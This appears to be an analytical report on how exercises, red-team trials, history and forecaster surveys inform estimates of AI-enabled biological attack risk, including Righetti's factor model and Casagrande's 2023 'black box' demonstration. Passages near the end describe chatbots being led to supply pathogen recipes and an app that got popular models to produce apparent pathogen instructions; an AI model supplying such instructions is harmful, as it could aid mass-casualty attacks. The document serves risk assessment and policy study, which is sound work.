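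Risk is the number of attempts multiplied by other factors, so if AI doesn't affect the number of attempts, that number cancels out when researchers compare the risk with and without AI. They can then learn that a model raises the risk by half without knowing whether attempts happen every year or once a century. That may be enough for a company deciding which of two models needs more safeguards, but a government deciding how much to spend on biodefence needs the absolute risk, which can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

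### Which factor each exercise informs

| Factor | Exercises that inform it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | None | Nothing |
| Planning | Red-team exercises such as RAND's | Judges' scores, which nobody knows how to convert into probabilities |
| Acquiring materials | Red-team exercises, in part | Judges' opinions of a plan to get them |
| Production | Laboratory trials | Success rates on harmless tasks |
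| Delivery | Cyber red teams and wargames, with no real equivalent in biology | Access to a system, or delays under the game's rules |
| Detection and response | Tabletop exercises and wargames | Decisions and disagreements, but seldom a failure rate |
| Deaths | None | An assumption, sometimes from an epidemic model |

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, has made the most detailed public attempt to turn such results into a risk estimate. The estimate covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who don't work for a state or terrorist organisation. It multiplies six factors: how many people have the necessary education and money, what share of them could make a virus, what share of those could also overcome the practical obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic,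 and how many people would die.

Righetti estimates that, with current tools, about 89,000 people could do it and the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%. In the main AI scenario, a model enables another 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus and helps them write attack plans that would average 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The number of capable people then rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1%. Most of the newcomers have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try.

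Part of the sevenfold rise comes from another assumption, that people without a doctorate become twice as likely to try once AI has improved their chances. Without it, multiplying Righetti's rounded figures gives a rise of a little over four times. The assumption is reasonable, but no trial has tested it.

A plan score of 7 ought to improve the attackers' chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, but Righetti leaves that chance unchanged, reasoning that help from AI roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who now reach that stage. As a result, a plan score twice as high as that of RAND's internet-only teams makes no visible difference to the final risk. Righetti may be right, but another analyst could assume a large difference, and RAND's experiment provides little evidence for choosing between the two assumptions.

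Righetti rates the evidence about attempts as weak and expects research to improve it less than the evidence about the other factors. Two of Righetti's methods give estimates that differ tenfold. Counting past plotters who might have tried to start an epidemic if they had been able to gives about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Assuming that such attempts are as common as publicly known plots to assassinate a US president gives about 0.1. Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for biologists with doctorates. The range around each estimate spans a factor of 100, much wider than the sevenfold effect of AI.

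Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI scenario and 0.6% with it. Their similarity to Righetti's estimates is mildly reassuring, though the reviewers used Righetti's model with their own numbers after reading the reasoning behind it.

### What methodologists say about wargames

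Wargaming specialists have long been cautious about their own method. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College argued that every game simplifies conflict and that analysts have to distinguish between what they can learn from the players' decisions and what the simplification caused. He treated the results as indications that need further work, and did not think a game could predict the outcome of a war.

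Reddie and colleagues argued in *Next-Generation Wargames* (*Science*, 2018) that traditional games have few players and are hard to repeat under the same conditions, so analysts can't separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the players. They proposed online games that many people could play while researchers varied one feature at a time.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider are more positive in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*. Nuclear crises are rare and governments keep their deliberations secret, so a game may be the only chance to watch a group make that kind of decision. Senior players bring experience that students lack, but they are few and have little time, so organisers who recruit them usually get a more realistic game with a small sample. Sponsors and designers can also steer a game towards the answer they expect.

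Repeating a game helps only if researchers count correctly. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise had 119 participants but only ten sessions, and people in the same session influence one another, so for most purposes the sample is ten. Suppose RAND had told five groups, chosen at random, that the release was accidental and the other five that it was deliberate. If four of the "deliberate" groups and one of the "accidental" groups had recommended a military response, the difference would look large. Yet if the story made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten:

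(25 + 1) ÷ 252 ≈ 0.10

Of the 252 ways to divide ten groups into two sets of five, 26 (about 1 in 10) give a split this lopsided or worse. With twenty sessions and the same proportions, the share falls to about 1 in 87. An organiser who wants to claim causation therefore needs random assignment and probably a couple of dozen sessions, unless the effect is overwhelming. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with its 580 players, shows that this is possible.

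Even then, the claim would be about decisions: RAND could establish that officials respond more aggressively to a deliberate release without learning anything about how often one will occur. Recruiting better players doesn't fix this, because organisers can invite real officials to take part but always have to use substitutes for the terrorists.

### How rare biological attacks have been

The exercises can't supply the number of attempts, so analysts turn to history. In RAND's planning study, Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks. They gave the share as 0.0001%, but this is a slip:

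36 ÷ 209,706 ≈ 0.00017 = 0.017%

The correct figure is about 1 in 5,800, not the printed 1 in a million, which is too low by a factor of roughly 170. Biological attacks are still very rare.

Even when calculated correctly, the percentage of terrorist attacks that are biological doesn't measure the danger of a biological attack. If terrorists carried out twice as many bombings, the percentage would fall even if the biological threat stayed the same. The count also mixes very different events, none of which resembles the scenarios in the exercises. The two best-known American cases, the Rajneeshee cult's salmonella poisonings in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in total.

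Analysts could learn more from failed attempts, but the records are poor. Righetti cites a University of Maryland database that records 130 attempts by non-state groups or individuals to obtain biological agents, 26 of them successful. Such a database may miss plots that were abandoned or that police stopped quietly. Public sources show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that more than ten people a year actually intended to cause such incidents.

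No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, but that record does not rule out a substantial annual risk. If the annual chance were p, the chance of fifty years without such an event would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 5.8%. Fifty years without one is therefore compatible with any annual risk from zero to nearly 6%, even if the risk was constant throughout.

### Why biological attacks have been so rare

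The reason successful attacks have been rare would be a better guide to the future than their rarity alone. Two worlds could each average one successful biological attack every thousand years for different reasons. In one, somebody tries every year with a 0.1% chance of success. In the other, somebody tries once every 500 years with a 50% chance. A count of past successful attacks could not distinguish the two. But if an AI system raised everyone's chance of success to 50%, the first world would average a successful attack every two years, while the rate in the second would not change.

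*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 workshop of specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. One of the workshop's main conclusions was that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". Technical barriers seemed low and deterrence weak. Other weapons may have looked more promising, or the taboo against biological weapons may have been stronger than people often assume.

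The session on terrorism did offer an explanation, however. Most terrorists, including those able to develop a biological weapon, want a dramatic attack that people immediately connect with their cause. A disease spreads slowly and may look natural, so explosives suit them better. Apocalyptic groups don't have this reason for restraint, but they are few and usually too small to develop a weapon.

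Participants in the terrorism session thought that making a usable weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI, because storage, transport and delivery each require their own skills. This is hard to reconcile with the workshop summary's description of technical barriers as low. The summary may combine the opinions of different people, or its description may apply to states.

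If the explanation for terrorism is right, the past rarity of these attacks is a good guide to the behaviour of most terrorist organisations, because a chatbot doesn't make a slow, anonymous weapon any better at publicising a cause. It is a poor guide to the behaviour of groups like Aum Shinrikyo and the fictional KILL-9, which are rare but have been held back by how hard the attacks are to carry out. The failures on record suggest that attacks have been rare at least partly because people tried and failed. How large a part this played is uncertain, since Righetti found only about two cases in thirty years of science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic weapon if they could.

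### What forecasters expect

When direct evidence is this thin, researchers can also ask people for their best guess. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, asked about the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that LLMs had acquired several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

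The fivefold rise isn't a measurement of uplift, because the experts may have been allowing for other advances too. A world whose chatbots match the best virologists probably also has better design tools and laboratory robots. The historical record does little to distinguish between the two figures. The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would be about 86% if the annual risk were 0.3%, and 47% if it were 1.5%.

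The institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site laboratory trial, before and after they knew its result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI, and 12% of those without it, to finish the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists had the least accurate median forecasts, at 40% with AI and 30% without. People who do this work every day seem to have underestimated how hard it is for beginners, although a sample of 17 virologists is too small to be conclusive.

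The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The small change makes sense because the trial provided evidence about only one of the factors that are multiplied to estimate the risk. The forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of whether novices could complete the full process of making a virus.

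They also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the total. One way to make sense of this is to suppose that a share s of the risk comes from people whose success AI multiplies by five, while the rest stays the same:

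(1 − s) + 5s = 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so s ≈ 0.33

On this reading, forecasters attributed about a third of the danger to novices and the rest to trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents. The institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents, so none of these percentages is an estimate of the risk of an attack.

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before the results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. The range was much narrower in the second survey. But by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about biology.

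These estimates are still useful because forecasters have to state how much a given result should change their minds, and Active Site can compare the institute's predictions with the results of later trials. Forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A result of 25% would show that they had badly misjudged the pace of progress.

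### The case against vivid hypotheticals

Arnold and Mauroni, both specialists in chemical and biological weapons policy, argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that scenarios about AI and biological weapons do harm by drawing attention away from existing threats. They point out that Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine and that China's military is rethinking biological warfare, while headlines are mostly about chatbots and engineered diseases.

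Arnold and Mauroni see this as part of a pattern. After the attacks of September 2001, people from other fields filled the debate with untested scenarios about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and weapons specialists went unheard. Interest then collapsed when the United States found no such weapons in Iraq, and the US government had to improvise when Syria used chemical weapons. They fear a repeat because the government has closed or shrunk many of the offices whose staff could tell a serious scenario from a fanciful one.

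They say the concern about AI may be valid, but they want a proper threat assessment, based on more than a proof of concept, before that concern displaces work on weapons that states already have. Most exercises in this field don't meet that standard, because a script that makes the attack succeed doesn't show that the attack is even plausible.

The evidence that hypotheticals have displaced real work is weaker. Arnold and Mauroni report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for twenty years, and they argue that officials now have to spread it over more imagined weapons. But they don't identify a programme against chloropicrin, or any other existing weapon, that lost money to one about AI. By their own account, the recent closures came from a government that was cutting staff. That government also cut people who worked on engineered pandemics,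 which would be odd if frightening scenarios were driving spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House biosecurity team dwindled after President Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

Organisers can reply, as Girven does, that exercises are for preparing rather than predicting. A fire drill can reveal a locked exit whatever the chance of a fire. RAND's participants likewise learned that they didn't know how to shut down vulnerable systems, a gap that would matter in many kinds of crisis.

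Preparing for an attack without estimating its likelihood makes sense for measures that are useful in many situations. Better outbreak surveillance, spare ventilators and a back channel to Beijing are worth having even if nobody ever designs a virus with AI. It makes less sense for measures that only help against an AI-enabled attack, such as restricting access to biological design tools. These hinder legitimate researchers and compete for money with protection against weapons that armies already use. Choosing between them requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each threat is.

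Arnold and Mauroni's most practical proposal is that technology companies could fund work such as the University of Maryland database. The US government stopped funding the database in 2024, and its team can no longer maintain it properly. Company funding would probably improve the estimate of attempts per year more than another tabletop exercise would, and at a modest cost.

### Rocco Casagrande's black box

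Some organisers and researchers aim to persuade officials as well as to learn. The most famous example is Rocco Casagrande's demonstration in April 2023. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, led Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that later helped design RAND's experiment and OpenAI's trial. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how he walked into the White House grounds with a small black box. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

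Accounts differ on which chatbot was involved. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) reproduces passages from the Bloomberg article that name Anthropic's Claude and describe how Anthropic allowed Casagrande to brief the government. Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, names ChatGPT. In both accounts, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, obtained the materials.

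The chemist who writes the blog Chemjobber thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, because synthetic DNA isn't infectious until someone does skilled laboratory work. This is a fair objection to treating the box as evidence about production, the step where Aum Shinrikyo failed. The box was better evidence about acquiring materials, although a DNA supplier would be especially likely to trust an established professor. Two experts had prepared the demonstration, so it showed nothing about what a novice could do. It also included no comparison with a search engine.

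Some retellings left out those limits. In *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, Hiebert (2025) wrote that the stunt confirmed anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction.

Casagrande was more careful in writing. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, describes a test in which leading models were asked several dozen questions about biological weapons, at least ten times each. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. An expert can pick the right answer out of ten, but a novice may not be able to. Casagrande acknowledged that nobody had yet done a comparison large enough to establish how much the models would help an attacker.

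The December statement to senators also described teams with a chatbot in RAND's experiment as significantly better at planning the operational side of an attack, but cautioned that the finding was preliminary. RAND's final report the next month showed no statistically significant improvement.

TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes a more recent demonstration, shown privately to officials. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, built an app that got popular models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. As with RAND's early transcripts, the text alone doesn't show how much the models added.

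### Effects on policy

Bloomberg (2024) credits Casagrande's briefing with alarming White House officials about the danger. Six months later, President Biden signed the executive order on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that readers might be surprised to find biosecurity provisions in an order about AI. The provisions covered model testing, company reports, reviews of federal data and the screening of DNA orders.

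The timing suggests that the briefing had some influence on the order, but the public evidence doesn't show more than that. Officials were hearing about biological risks from several sources in 2023, including the AI companies, and none of these accounts links a particular clause of the order to the black box.

An exercise's effect on a decision is easier to trace when the same organisation was responsible for both, as with CISA's playbook and Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

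Attention from the White House did not last, and Trump revoked Biden's order. A later executive order renewed the condition that federally funded researchers buy DNA from companies that screen orders, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a way to enforce it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which staged Clade X, had made this one of its main recommendations for the plan. The detailed rules were due on 1 August 2025. A year after that date, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the administration had been slow to replace Biden-era directives and had cast doubt on the existing screening policy. The Livermore participants similarly described a country that was standing down its biosecurity institutions just as AI and biology had become a central topic.

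Publicity could also increase the number of attempted attacks. A demonstration that convinces senators that a chatbot makes biological weapons easy to build may also convince a would-be attacker, even if the claim is false. Zhang and colleagues call this danger an "attention hazard" in their trial of novices. They published anyway because they thought that concealing the result would leave defenders unprepared. Righetti notes that COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda, despite years of constant news about what a virus can do. An individual who answers to no organisation might react differently.
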